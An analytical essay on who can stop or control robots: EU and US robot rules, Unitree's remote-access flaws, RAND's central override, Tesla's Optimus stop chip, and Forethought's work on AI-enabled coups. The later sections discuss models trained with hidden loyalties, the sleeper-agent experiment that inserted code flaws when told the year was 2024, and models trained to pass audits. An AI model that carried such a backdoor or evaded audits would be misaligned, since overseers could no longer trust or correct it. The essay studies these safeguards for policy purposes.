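A company providing such a service would have to assess the risk that people will use it for abuse, reduce that risk, and then assess what remains. Some risk always remains because no detection system is perfect, and Akalin and Giaretta expect this to create constant pressure for more monitoring. In a robot, that could include cameras and microphones in a bedroom. They also warn that attackers could exploit the monitoring channels, first to steal recordings and then perhaps to take control of the robot. They imagine a lonely man whose care robot reports that he has skipped his pills, and later refuses to open the door because opening it might be unsafe.

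The original 2022 proposal would have let courts or other authorities order companies to detect abuse material. In late 2025 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, removed these orders from its version and made scanning formally voluntary, but kept the duties to assess and reduce risks. At the last confirmed update, in February 2026, Parliament, the Council and the Commission were still negotiating the final text.

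The law would probably not reach far into robotics. Neither the proposal nor its explanatory memorandum mentions robots, and the definition excludes services in which communication is only a minor extra. There would be a strong case for excluding a humanoid that carries laundry and can also make video calls. Even the abandoned detection orders concerned abuse material and attempts to solicit children, so they would not have required a robot to report skipped pills or lock a door. Supporters can point to the sharp rise in abuse material that the EU and Europol reported in 2020. If a robot lets strangers talk to a child in private, exempting it just because it has a body would be hard to justify.

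Akalin and Giaretta present their paper as a warning, not a prediction, and it is useful mainly for telepresence robots. Scanning would let companies, and through them the authorities, learn what happens near a robot. It would not let the state command the robot, so their phrase "robot control" overstates the proposal. Lawmakers could remove much of the uncertainty by stating which robots count as communication services and by limiting any checks to messages and calls instead of everything the robot sees.

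### A leased humanoid in a care home

Suppose a private care home leases a new two-legged humanoid robot in March 2027. The robot carries meals and laundry, walks beside residents on their way to lunch, and uses software that infers from their faces whether they are distressed. The maker supervises it remotely.

The care home's staff can stop the robot with the maker's controls, and the remote supervisor can stop it through the supervisory function. A resident may press a stop button if one is within reach. But none of the three laws entitles her to a button or spoken command that she can use while she is in bed with the robot leaning over her.

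In March 2027 the Machinery Regulation may require a supervisory function, but the AI Act does not yet require the home to assign anyone to watch the robot. It remains uncertain whether anyone must oversee the software that keeps the robot from falling on a resident. From 2 December 2027 the home would need a competent overseer for the emotion-recognition software that reads residents' faces, and might have to train someone to do this, unless the same model was already on the market before that date and its design has not changed significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, so a municipal care home might face a duty that a private one avoids.

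| Party | May stop the robot | Must watch it | May see its records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | Yes, through the remote supervisor | Provides the supervisory function where required | Yes, within its contract with the home and privacy law |
| Leasing company | Only if the lease allows it | No | Possibly, as a second user |
| Care home | Yes, through its staff | For emotion recognition from December 2027, with exceptions; otherwise unclear | Yes, as a user, but needs a legal basis for residents' personal data |
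| Resident or visitor | No guaranteed right | No | Own personal data, under the GDPR |
| Public authority | By ordering the maker or home to act | No, but can inspect | Safety logs, on a reasoned request |

If the robot injures a resident, her family may be able to get more records through the courts. The EU's revised product liability rules let courts order companies to disclose evidence once a claim looks plausible. The rules cover products that makers put on the market after 9 December 2026.

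The home could make residents' right to stop the robot a condition of the lease, so that they have it before any incident occurs. The Machinery Regulation allows any number of stop controls, so the home could ask for a wireless button beside each bed and a spoken command that works for anyone. Before signing, it should have residents, including those with weak voices or unsteady hands, try both while the robot is carrying a tray.

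## Makers' remote access and the proposal for a central override

A care home can put a stop button beside every bed and still not know who else can control its robot. In spring 2025, security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre reported that Unitree had installed a remote-access service on its four-legged robot, the Go1. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) reports that outsiders could use the service to locate a Go1, watch through its cameras and in some cases take full control. Unitree did not document the service or give owners a chance to accept or refuse it, according to the vulnerability notice *CVE-2025-2894*.

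### What researchers found in Unitree's robots

The researchers identified 1,919 of these robots, according to ZME Science's *These robot dogs kept going viral on social media*. Field Effect, a security company, says that nearly 2,000 devices had connected to the service but only two were active at the time, so the total is not the number of homes and laboratories that strangers could watch at once. Robots at MIT, Princeton and Carnegie Mellon could have been vulnerable at some point.

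Unitree revoked the access two days after the report and later shut down the service. The company said that hackers had illegally obtained a management key, that its newer models were unaffected, and that many robots on the market had such services. If many robots do have them, owners of other brands have reason to worry too. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' committee on China, called the access an intentional breach of national security. Makris told Axios that it might have been sloppy programming. Intent matters in deciding how to punish Unitree, but it doesn't change the risk to the robot's owner.

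On 20 September 2025 the same researchers disclosed a worse flaw in newer Unitree machines, the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids. An attacker could take over one robot and use it to infect others nearby. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) describes this as probably the first major public exploit of a commercial humanoid. Nobody seems to have published a count of the affected robots. Police in Nottinghamshire, England, had begun testing a Go2, and Makris says they ignored the researchers' attempts to warn them.

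Makris and Finisterre had first contacted Unitree in May, and the company stopped replying in July. Nine days after the disclosure, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon. Until then, owners could do little except isolate their robots from other networks.

Some of the G1's remote connections do not require an intruder. An audit led by Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the security company Alias Robotics, found that the robot sends status data to outside servers every five minutes without telling the operator, according to Piacente (2026) in *Los robots humanoides usados por las fuerzas de seguridad pueden ser fácilmente*. IEEE Spectrum adds that the servers are in China and that the data could include sound, pictures and information about the surroundings. In their December 2025 talk *Skynet Starter Kit*, Qu, Xu and Xiao reported that a flaw in Unitree's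 cloud service had let them take over any G1 connected to the internet.

Unitree responded better in 2026, when the researcher Olivier Laflamme reported further flaws in the G1. The company fixed the part of the problem in its cloud service within about two months and paid a $5,000 reward (Paganini, *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, 2026). Laflamme showed that one G1 could attack another, but he tested this with only two robots in the same room. Flaws inside the robot take longer to repair, and by 27 August nobody had publicly confirmed a corrected version of the robot's software (SC Media, *Two root remote code execution flaws found in Unitree G1 EDU robot*, 2026).

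Laflamme also warned that an intruder could disable the G1's collision detection and other safety checks. If a stop button relies on the same software, an intruder might disable that too, and a hotel guest would find out only by pressing it.

Unitree attracts attention partly because its robots are cheap enough for researchers to buy. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) describes flaws in Shark's robot vacuums and in a robot dog from the American company Ghost Robotics. There seems to be no public report of anyone using these flaws to injure a person.

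### The American restrictions

American politicians have concentrated on where robots come from. On 26 March, Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Chuck Schumer, a Democrat, introduced the *American Security Robotics Act of 2026*. The House version, introduced on 2 April, would forbid federal agencies to buy ground robots, including humanoids, from companies based in adversary countries such as China or controlled by those countries' governments.

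One year after the bill became law, agencies would also have to stop operating such robots, even through contractors. Nobody could spend federal grants on buying or running them, so a university could not use one to operate a G1. The departments of defence, homeland security, state and justice could make exceptions in the national interest. They could use the robots for purposes such as security research, or cut off all data exchange with the maker and confirm that no cybersecurity risk remained. Cutting the connection would also prevent the maker from updating the robots, so the department would have to repair any later flaws itself.

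The Senate bill was still in committee in mid-June, according to wtfvote.us's *American Security Robotics Act of 2026* (2026), and there seems to be no record of later progress. On 22 July the House passed its annual defence bill with a separate ban, which would stop the Pentagon from buying humanoids made by foreign adversaries, as the law firm Cleary Gottlieb (2026) explains. By mid-October the Senate's defence bill had passed only in committee, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026).

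The restrictions already in force come from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which on 28 July 2026 put foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" on its list of equipment that poses an unacceptable security risk. New models on the list can't get the FCC authorisation that most electronic devices need before they can be sold in the United States. The official notice, FCC (2026), quotes security agencies' concern that hostile actors could "remotely commandeer" the robots or use them to watch Americans. The FCC must follow the agencies' findings, and only the Department of War, as the administration calls the defence department, can exempt a robot.

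The rule applies to any mobile robot produced abroad, whatever the maker's nationality. Tom's Hardware's *Foreign-made robot vacuums caught up in FCC robot ban* points out that the definition covers connected ground robots heavier than 4.4 pounds, including many vacuum cleaners.

Robots already in the country are largely unaffected. According to an FCC fact sheet (2026), shops may keep selling models authorised earlier, owners may keep using them, and the rule does not apply to the federal government's own purchases. The waiver announced in the FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions on Certain Class* (2026) also allows foreign makers to keep sending software updates to these models until at least 1 January 2029. This makes sense because a robot without updates would keep its known flaws. But if the danger is a malicious update, the companies that worry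 the agencies can still send one to every connected robot they have sold in the country.

By late October the government had exempted products made by at least seven robot companies, according to Steptoe's *FCC Announces Further Covered List Conditional Approvals* (2026). The companies include Husqvarna of Sweden, which makes robotic lawn mowers, and Matic of California, which makes a floor cleaner. Applicants must describe their ownership and supply chains and present a plan to move production to the United States. Moving production may create American jobs, but it does not make a robot harder to hack. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Did the FCC just ban foreign robots* supports the restrictions and describes them as primarily a security measure but also as industrial policy.

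Even an honest American maker would have a lot of power over its customers' robots. The Body Problem's *Designed In* imagines a logistics company with 300 robots in a dozen warehouses. A reputable domestic maker sends an update that improves the robots' grip by 4% in tests but slows them by 12% in certain aisles. Because the update changes a learned model, even the maker can't list every change in behaviour, and the logistics company has no practical way to check what changed. It accepts the update anyway, since updates are how the robots improve.

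The essay proposes that owners have the right to check which software a robot is running, confirm that nobody has changed it without their consent, and use the robot offline. These rights would have helped the Go1's buyers, although few people could do the checks themselves. A hotel or care home that leases its robot would need the same rights in its contract, and its guests or residents would still depend on the hotel or home to exercise them.

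### RAND's plan for taking back control

In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) of the American research organisation RAND consider what would happen if somebody seized many robots at once. They count cars, drones and household machines as robots, and note that these far outnumber US federal workers and soldiers. Many robots could share the same vulnerability. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, could help an attacker break into them and then direct them all. The researchers conclude that a single software update may be enough to put millions of robots under hostile control.

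Unitree's history supports part of this argument. Two people found a flaw across four models without AGI, and other researchers reached every connected G1 through one cloud service. The figure of "millions" is less convincing, because most of these machines could do little damage. Vermeer and colleagues acknowledge that a hacked Roomba is much less dangerous than a hacked humanoid, and humanoids so far number only in the tens of thousands. The paper gives no estimate of how likely a mass attack is. Still, the number of capable robots is growing quickly, and a hijacked driverless taxi could already kill someone.

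The researchers offer several example policies and say that each would need careful study before anyone adopted it. The weaknesses in this table are not from their paper.

| Example policy | What it is for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Robots accept wireless signals only from authorised sources | Keeps strangers from steering them | An authorised person can still misuse the connection |
| Encrypted channel for human controllers or an "overwatch authority" | Moves malfunctioning or hijacked robots away from hazards | Gives attackers one valuable target |
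| Updates only at rest, by wire, at authorised charging stations | Prevents changes during a task and makes hijacking harder | The station would also deliver a corrupted official update |
| Receivers for keep-away signals | Keeps robots clear of aircraft, refineries and similar sites | False signals could trap robots or drive them elsewhere |
| Remote safe shutdown | Stops malfunctioning robots | A false order could stop a whole fleet |
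| Status beacon | Tells people and machines nearby where a robot is and how it is working | A hijacked robot could report that all is well |

Updating by wire would slow an attack less than it might seem, because a home robot that charges every night could receive a corrupted update within a day. Makers could slow an attack further by updating 1% of their robots first and waiting a week before updating the rest, except when a patch is urgent.

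The beacon could be the most useful of these policies for bystanders. If it also identified the company running the robot, a guest could use a phone to find out whom to call. China's planned identity codes would not allow this. But the beacon should not reveal to burglars that a family's robot is alone in the house.

A robot receiving a shutdown order would first avoid people, then critical infrastructure, and then go to a safe place to await repair. These priorities are sensible for a humanoid carrying a tray through a crowd, but they require the robot to see, plan and walk after the order arrives, using software that a hijacker may control.

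### One receiver, many targets

Suppose attackers corrupt an update and take control of 10,000 humanoids. Some are in crowded hotels, and others are in warehouses with nobody there to press a stop button. The maker may have lost control of its own servers. If every robot had a working shutdown receiver, one authority could order them all to stop within seconds, and the police would not have to find them one by one.

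The compulsory receiver would also let an attacker stop 10,000 robots that were working properly. The FCC's notice also lists foreign power inverters, which connect solar panels and batteries to the grid, partly because foreign firms might turn them off remotely. Although the FCC did not intend it, this is an argument against the receiver, which would create a similar danger for robots. Stopped machines can hurt people too, as when stalled Waymos held up an ambulance during San Francisco's power cut.

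A government might also use the receiver for purposes unrelated to safety. It could halt robots delivering food to strikers or filming the police at a demonstration. If overwatch staff could steer robots as well as stop them, they could send robots to break up the demonstration.

Whether the receiver is worth having depends on how likely and how harmful each kind of misuse is. In simplified form, it reduces the expected harm if

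p₁ × s × H₁ > p₂ × H₂

Here p₁ is the chance in a given year that someone hijacks the fleet, H₁ is the harm this would do, and s is the share of that harm the receiver would prevent. p₂ is the chance that someone misuses the receiver, and H₂ is the resulting harm.

Suppose a hijacking would do 100 units of harm and the receiver would prevent 80% of it. If the receiver could only stop robots, and a false shutdown did 20 units of harm, it would be worthwhile if misuse was less than four times as likely as hijacking. If the receiver also let people steer the robots, misuse could do as much harm as a hijacking, and the receiver would be worthwhile only if misuse was less than 0.8 times as likely. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real probabilities, but the comparison strongly favours a receiver that can only stop robots.

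Encryption would help keep outsiders from sending false orders. It would not stop an official who was allowed to send orders from abusing that power, and it would fail if somebody stole the key. Unitree says hackers got into its Go1 service with a stolen management key. Splitting the key between separate bodies would make both theft and abuse harder.

A genuine stop order may not work on a hijacked robot. If the receiver passes the order to the robot's main computer, an intruder who controls that computer can ignore it. If the receiver bypasses the computer and cuts the power, nearly all 10,000 humanoids could fall. Even with uncompromised software, the failure rate in Long and colleagues' simulations would mean about 360 failed stops.

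A better design would give each robot a small separate computer that can only balance the robot and stop it. Nobody could change its software remotely. Elon Musk has described a similarly unchangeable stop command for Tesla's Optimus. Such a computer would add to the cost and would need working sensors and motors, but it would make an ordinary stop button much more reliable.

An attacker on another continent can't press a local switch. If each of a hotel's robots has a stop button and a switch that physically disconnects it from every network, the hotel does not depend on a distant authority's judgement. Local switches are slower than a central override against a mass hijacking, because somebody has to reach each robot. However, they would still work if the radio network failed, and they let people who can see what a robot is doing stop it.

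Having several independent makers limits the damage from any one flaw. Suppose each maker has a 5% chance per year of losing control of its fleet. With a single maker, there is a 5% chance that every robot is compromised. With ten makers of equal size and independent software, the average share of robots compromised is still 5%. The chance that at least one maker has an incident rises to about 40%, but the chance of losing half the robots or more drops to about one in 16,000.

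The humanoid market offers less of this protection than the example, because three companies dominate it. Makers may also share computers, cloud services and AI models, so a single flaw could affect several of them. AUVSI (2026), a trade association that wants tighter limits on Chinese robots, told Congress that Chinese makers shipped about 90% of the world's humanoids in 2025, so American restrictions could at first reduce the choice further. A compulsory receiver built to one design would give every maker's robots the same weakness. If governments require receivers, each maker should use its own keys and, where practical, its own software.

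### Who should be able to stop a fleet

Vermeer and colleagues call for dedicated institutions to manage these risks, but leave open who would act as the overwatch authority. They mention three American agencies as imperfect models: the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates flying; the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents; and the Transportation Security Administration, which screens passengers. They also compare human control of robots to air traffic control. But an overwatch authority with full override would have more power than an air traffic controller, because a pilot can refuse a controller's instruction in an emergency, while a robot with no pilot would obey.

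The maker is a poor choice to hold the receiver's key, although it knows its robots best. The receiver would be needed most when somebody has broken into the maker's systems or the maker itself is hostile. The police can act quickly, but they would be tempted to use the receiver at protests. A court is more independent but usually too slow. A civilian safety agency with an officer on duty at all hours seems the best choice, provided that it can't act alone.

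In most emergencies, officials could give their orders to the company, as California's emergency crews do with driverless taxis. They would use the receiver only if the company did not answer or had lost control of its robots. A duty officer and an on-call judge could each hold part of the key, so that both had to approve a shutdown. A shutdown order would cover one fleet in one area and expire after four hours unless a court extended it. Getting the judge's approval might take several minutes, which could be dangerous during an attack, but people near the robots could press the stop buttons in the meantime.

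The agency should publicly report every use of the receiver within a few days, and a separate body should investigate what happened, as the National Transportation Safety Board does after a plane crash. Owners should receive compensation for mistaken shutdowns. Without it, a hotel or warehouse would bear the cost of an error it couldn't prevent, and the agency would have less reason to be careful.

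Any exemption for the government's own robots would need care. The FCC's restrictions already leave out federal purchases. If police robots had no receiver, they would be the only robots still moving after a general shutdown. Police robots should therefore carry one too, and the police should not hold any part of the key. The case for exempting military robots is stronger, since an enemy would try to use the receiver in a war.

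Vermeer and colleagues want governments to act before robots spread, because designs are cheaper to change now. That is a good argument for requiring makers to disclose all remote access and to fit a network switch and a separate stopping computer. These measures would be useful even if nobody attacked a fleet. The case for a central radio receiver is weaker while nobody has settled who may use it. Makers could leave room for one beside the stopping computer, and legislatures could decide on the key and its safeguards before anyone connects the receiver.

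## Tesla's Optimus: who controls the company that controls the robots

A separate stopping computer in each robot would limit the damage from a bad update, but someone at the manufacturer would still decide which updates to send. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has spoken publicly about who should hold this power. Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, is not yet on sale. According to Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves*, the company has begun production in Fremont, California, on a line meant to reach a million robots a year, and plans to deliver the first ones to outside companies at the end of 2027. Between 10,000 and 20,000 robots will practise tasks in an "Optimus Academy" to improve one shared AI model.

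### Musk's two proposals

Musk made the first proposal in a TED interview in 2022. Teslarati's *Elon Musk on Optimus humanoid robot production and price* quotes him as saying that each robot should have a local ROM chip that "cannot be updated over the air", and that the robot should stop if anyone said "stop stop stop". ROM, or read-only memory, holds instructions fixed at the factory. The chip would give owners, users and bystanders the same right to stop the robot, without an app or an account. It would also prevent Tesla from removing the command later.

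Tesla does not seem to have published anything about such a stop in Optimus. Tesla Mag's *Optimus* (2026), a summary of the company's official statements up to 8 November, covers production, chips and delivery dates but no local stop. Tesla may still be working on one, and it has a year before the first deliveries, but customers should not count on a stop until Tesla describes the design.

Musk's second proposal was about his own power. On 22 October 2025, two weeks before shareholders voted on a pay package worth up to a trillion dollars, he told investors that the money was not the point. Electrek's *Elon Musk says he needs $1 trillion to control Tesla’s robot army* quotes his main worry, that he might build an "enormous robot army" and then be "ousted". He wanted "a strong influence" over it, though not control. He may have meant only a large number of robots by "army", since Tesla says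 Optimus is for dangerous and repetitive jobs. Electrek, which is fiercely critical of Musk, took the word literally and replied that anyone who controls an army must be removable.

Musk has said that a stake in Tesla in the mid-20s per cent would give him enough influence while still letting shareholders fire him if he went "insane" (Fore, 2025, *Elon Musk defends $1 trillion pay package*). In early 2024 he had already asked for about 25% of the votes, and said he would otherwise prefer to build new products outside Tesla.

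There is a reasonable case for a stake of this size. A founder who owns a quarter of a company loses a lot if its robots hurt people, and can resist investors who want to rush a product to market. But this assumes that the founder has good judgement and keeps it. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay by an AI safety researcher, argues against relying on trusted rulers. It credits checks and balances for the survival of American democracy, since not every president was a saint or a genius, and concludes that no one entity should be in charge of advanced AI.

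Tesla could adopt both of Musk's proposals because they concern different powers. The chip would let anyone within earshot of a robot stop it, and the stake would help Musk keep control of what all the robots do next.

### How removable Musk is

*Tesla shareholders approve $1 trillion pay package for Elon Musk* (Jacobs, 2025) reports that about 75% of the voting shares supported the package on 6 November 2025. To earn each of its 12 parts, Musk must raise Tesla's market value to a set level and meet an operational target, such as deploying a million Optimus robots. If he earned all 12, he would have about 29% of the votes, according to a Reuters analysis in CNA's *Musk's pay under a SpaceX-Tesla merger*.

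By October 2026 Musk had earned none of them. He still owned 19.8% of Tesla, according to Mint's *Tesla sets December vote on Elon Musk’s CEO role* (2026), up from about 13% a year earlier. The increase probably came mostly from his 2018 pay package, which the Delaware Supreme Court had reinstated. Tesla's corporate secretary votes the unearned shares in the same proportions as everyone else's, so they don't change the result.

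A simple formula shows how much influence a stake gives. If Musk casts a fraction s of the votes, his opponents can win a simple majority only if they get more than a fraction q of the other votes:

q = 0.5 / (1 − s)

If Musk holds 13% of the votes, defeating him takes 57% of the other votes (q). That rises to 62% if he holds 19.8%, 67% at 25% and 70% at 29%. A stake in the mid-20s therefore fits Musk's description, since two-thirds of the other votes could still defeat him. In practice q is higher, because many shareholders never vote, so a quarter of the shares carries more than a quarter of the votes cast.

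The way Tesla elects directors makes its chief executive harder to remove. The board can dismiss him, but shareholders elect only three of its nine members at each annual meeting, so replacing a majority takes two meetings. UA.News' *Tesla shareholders vote on Denholm's re-election* (2026) reports that 54% of the votes in November 2025 favoured electing every director annually. According to Tesla, that change needs the support of two-thirds of all shares, including those whose owners don't vote. At the turnout of the next annual meeting, it would have needed about 91% of the votes cast, and Musk could have blocked it alone.

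He did not need such protection at that meeting, on 3 December 2026. Shareholders re-elected him to the board for three years with 95.6% of the votes, according to Tesla Mag's *95,6 % pour Elon Musk, 75,6 % pour Robyn Denholm* (2026). Robyn Denholm, who chairs the board, received 75.6%. ISS and Glass Lewis, two firms that advise investment funds on how to vote, had recommended rejecting her. Musk had complained in 2025 that these firms effectively control companies in which index funds own many shares. But shareholders went against the firms' advice on both Denholm and Musk's pay package, which the firms had also opposed.

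A merger with Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, could make him impossible to remove. He has about 85% of the votes there because many of his shares carry ten votes each. Analysts at Barclays estimate that if SpaceX bought Tesla at the companies' current sizes, he would own 37% of the combined company and hold 56% of its votes, enough to outvote all the other shareholders together. The condition he set in 2024 and 2025 would then no longer hold. He might also receive some of his Tesla award without producing a million robots, since a takeover would cancel the operational targets.

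Denholm told the December meeting that the companies had not agreed to merge and might never do so, according to MarketBeat's *Tesla Explores Possible SpaceX Combination as Cybercab Takes Center Stage* (2026). Musk has said that a merger would need approval from a majority of all Tesla's shares, according to IBTimes UK's *Experts Call Elon Musk's 'Enormous Robot Army' a Total Distraction*. That vote may be the shareholders' last chance to keep the power to remove him.

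### Voting power and update power

This table separates shareholders' power to elect the board at an annual meeting from the power to decide what a robot does day to day. The entries for the board and the chief executive describe how companies usually work, because Tesla has not published who must approve an update to Optimus.

| Who | Power | Time needed | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | Elect three of nine directors a year | Two annual meetings to replace a majority | Musk's own votes |
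| Board | Dismisses the chief executive | Days | Some directors are close to Musk, including his brother |
| Chief executive | Decides which software the robots receive | Hours, once the software is ready | Employees have to cooperate |
| Person near a robot | Halts that robot, if Tesla fits the chip | Seconds | Works only within earshot |

Tesla's last two annual meetings were 56 weeks apart. If the Fremont factory built 20,000 robots a week, as Musk expects, Tesla would make more than 1.1 million robots over a gap that long and could update all of them many times before the next meeting.

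Dismissing a chief executive also doesn't change the software. If someone had secretly trained the shared model to obey one person, the robots would still obey that person after the board appointed a successor. Shareholders can therefore rely on their power to remove Musk, or anyone else, only if outsiders can check what the robots have learned.

Shareholders can only partly stand in for the public. They have some of the same interests, since an Optimus that injured people would probably lower Tesla's share price. But votes depend on how many shares someone owns, and a cleaner who works beside an Optimus may own none. People who save through a pension fund usually leave the voting to its managers. Most importantly, shareholders can profit from things that harm others. If a government bought 100,000 robots to watch its citizens, Tesla's revenue would rise.

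Shareholders also get few chances to vote on the robots themselves. The December ballot covered three directors, executive pay and the auditor, and included no shareholder proposals. A new programme will let small investors instruct certain platforms to vote their shares with the board at every future meeting. Investors can exclude mergers and contested elections, and can override the instruction at any time. This will probably raise turnout, but people will hand over their votes without considering the question, which is the same fault Musk finds in index funds.

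The public would get more protection from a veto over updates. Tesla could require two signatures before sending software to the whole fleet, one from its engineers and one from a safety officer whom only an outside body could appoint or dismiss. The officer would not design the robots or choose their tasks. Urgent security fixes could go out with only the engineers' signature if the officer reviewed them within a day or so.

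### Why coups have needed many people

The employees in the table also matter because they could refuse to help someone seize power. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that people who seize power have always needed soldiers to occupy buildings, officials to carry out orders, and workers to keep the economy going. Even dictators have to take into account that any of these people can refuse.

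More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but very few took place in mature democracies. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an August 2025 interview, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how coups work. Most soldiers want to avoid bloodshed and to end up on the winning side. The plotters therefore seize a few important buildings and a radio station, and announce that the army supports them. If nobody objects, each soldier concludes that the others have accepted the coup. A minority can win this way, but it has to persuade people, and in a democracy soldiers expect one another to obey the constitution.

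In an invented example of this protection, a plot needs 100 officers, and each has a 95% chance of going along with it. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them go along is 0.95^100, or 0.6%. If the plot needs only five, the chance is 77%. Real officers don't decide independently, because they watch one another and may join together if they expect the coup to succeed. Robots running the same model are the extreme case, because an order that works on one will probably work on all of them.

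Davidson told AXRP that a plotter might need only 10% of a robot army to be loyal to them, if the other 90% did nothing during a crisis. Robots could also make it easier to stay in power. A military government in Ghana eventually gave way because so much of society was unhappy with it, but a ruler with enough robots could replace people who went on strike.

Robots might become loyal to one person openly or in secret. In April 2025, Davidson said on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that open loyalty could begin as a mistake. An army might treat its first robots like guns and tanks, which cannot refuse an order, and rely on the law to hold anyone who gives an illegal order responsible. If the army kept that rule once robots could act alone, a head of state could order them to carry out a coup. A company would have to hide the loyalty, for example by training it into an AI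 model that later helped to build other models.

Robots built for civilian work could also give a company military power. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company has automated its own work and owns factories full of general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up, its chief executive has the robots build an army of small drones. The researchers therefore want to judge robots by what they could quickly be made to do, whatever their intended use. This would include Optimus if Tesla built millions of them. Musk has also suggested that Optimus could work in law enforcement, where people's willingness to refuse orders matters a great deal.

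Nothing suggests that Tesla has planned anything like this. Optimus is not a threat to any government today, since Tesla has delivered no robots to outside customers and the hands are still the hardest part to design. The argument is about what would happen if robots became as capable and numerous as Musk predicts.

### Remedies for robots

Forethought proposes several safeguards against AI-enabled coups. The table applies the ones that matter most for robots.

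| Safeguard | How it would work in a robot | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Obedience to the law | Refuses clearly illegal orders from anyone, including the maker | The law may be unclear or unjust |
| Audit for hidden loyalties | Outside experts examine the model, its training data and the code | A maker who knows the tests can train the model to pass them |
| Several independent suppliers | No single company's software controls most robots | Suppliers may share parts or AI models |
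| Divided command | No one person directs enough robots to seize power | Slower decisions in an emergency |
| Hard-coded off-switch | People can shut the robot down without relying on its AI model | Whoever holds the switch can misuse it |

A law-following robot would have a veto over illegal orders, as a soldier does. The maker would train it to refuse them, and independent teams would look for illegal orders it still obeyed. Audits need deep access, because a hidden loyalty might appear only in rare circumstances. In one experiment that Davidson described to 80,000 Hours, researchers at the AI company Anthropic built a model that wrote secure code when told the year was 2023 and inserted weaknesses when told it was 2024.

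Auditors could take a digital fingerprint of the approved model, and each robot could regularly check that its own copy still matched. This would reveal later tampering, but not a loyalty that someone had inserted before the audit. A model that improves through an Optimus Academy would change with every update, so auditors would have to repeat the audit each time. Davidson suggests storing a copy of each version securely. Better tests might expose a hidden loyalty in a stored copy years later, which would make inserting one riskier.

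Tesla is moving away from the third safeguard. It makes the robot and trains its model, and Tesla Mag reports that it is building a factory with SpaceX to produce chips for Optimus. Building everything in-house can make a robot cheaper and easier to repair, but it leaves few outsiders able to notice tampering. Davidson suggested on AXRP that one company's AI could control a robot while another's could shut it down. Tesla could do this without giving a competitor any power to command the robot, by buying the stop chip from an independent supplier that inspectors could audit separately.

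### Objections to the coup argument

Arms manufacturers already make enough weapons to overthrow many governments, but Davidson knows of none that has tried. He says this is because soldiers have to use the weapons, and because an army buys from several companies, which would have to conspire. Autonomous robots could remove the need for soldiers, and a single dominant AI developer could remove the need for a conspiracy between companies. This argument applies well to a future army that depends on one supplier, but less well to today's humanoids, since Tesla has rivals and no government depends on its robots for force.

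The technical obstacles are also large. Davidson told AXRP that a company could not be sure a hidden loyalty would stay hidden, because employees or customers might discover it with a new test. A modern army would also use hundreds of different systems for its drones, vehicles and communications, and somebody would have to build the loyalty into enough of them while the army's own experts were looking for spies. He sees these obstacles as a reason for hope, and thinks a head of state is in some ways better placed than a company, since a president can demand loyal robots openly. He estimated the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, a number he called "very made up".

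Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for AXRP, raised a different worry, that a chief executive who can train an AI to hide its loyalty should wonder whether it is also hiding aims of its own. That doubt might deter a cautious plotter. Davidson answered that companies will in any case release models they believe to be safe, and that training a model to be loyal to its maker need not make it more likely to turn against the maker.

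Filan raised the most difficult objection. The United States began with an illegal rebellion, and robots that always enforced existing law might have prevented it. Davidson accepted that even a carefully written rule could lock in too much. He suggested, among other things, that an AI could follow what it expected judges to decide if they were acting reasonably, but in a real constitutional crisis people disagree about which judges are reasonable. A more limited rule would avoid part of this problem by having robots refuse anyone's orders to use force against people and otherwise do ordinary work. They would then neither carry out a coup nor put down a rebellion, though a government could still use them to replace strikers.

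A leader who wanted power could also try to remove the safeguards first. Forethought concedes this, but expects that one person would struggle to cancel contracts and outside oversight, and that many people who might seize an easy opportunity would not go to great lengths to create one. That seems right, and it is a reason to adopt the safeguards before any company has a large fleet.

### Testing the chip that anyone can use

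Musk's spoken stop could be one of these safeguards. Forethought wants an off-switch that does not depend on a neural network. A ROM chip that worked independently of the main computer could provide one, without the key that remote shutdown requires. Three situations show what else the spoken stop would need.

A teenager could walk through a shop shouting the command at every robot as a prank. Requiring the word to be said three times prevents most accidental stops, but not deliberate ones. In most shops the harm would be a few minutes of lost work, and the staff can tell the teenager to leave. The robot should never start ignoring a person who has stopped it too often, because the next command might be serious. A recording played over loudspeakers would be worse, since it could stop every robot in a shopping centre. If somebody discovered an inaudible sound that the chip registered as the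 command, Tesla would have to replace the chips.

A robot is carrying medicine to a patient's house when a thief tells it to stop and reaches for the bag. The command should halt the robot's movement and nothing else. The robot would keep hold of the bag, keep recording and alert the operator. Only the user or operator could restart it, so the thief could not lead it away. He might still cut the bag open or put the robot in a van. Companies could reasonably send a person with the most valuable deliveries, since a robot that fought back would be more dangerous than the theft.

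In a hospital, an Optimus is lifting a man from his bed to a wheelchair when a visitor in the corridor shouts the command at another robot. If the Optimus lets go, the man falls, and if it freezes, he hangs in its arms. He would be safe lying or sitting on something firm, but an unchangeable chip can't easily work out where that is. It would be simpler for the chip to make the robot hold him steady, sound an alarm and wait for a nurse to lower him slowly with a mechanical release. Hospitals should not use a robot for lifting unless a nurse is close enough to reach that release.

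Each of these problems has a tolerable solution, but the robot would still need a button for people who cannot speak or who shout in a language the chip does not recognise.

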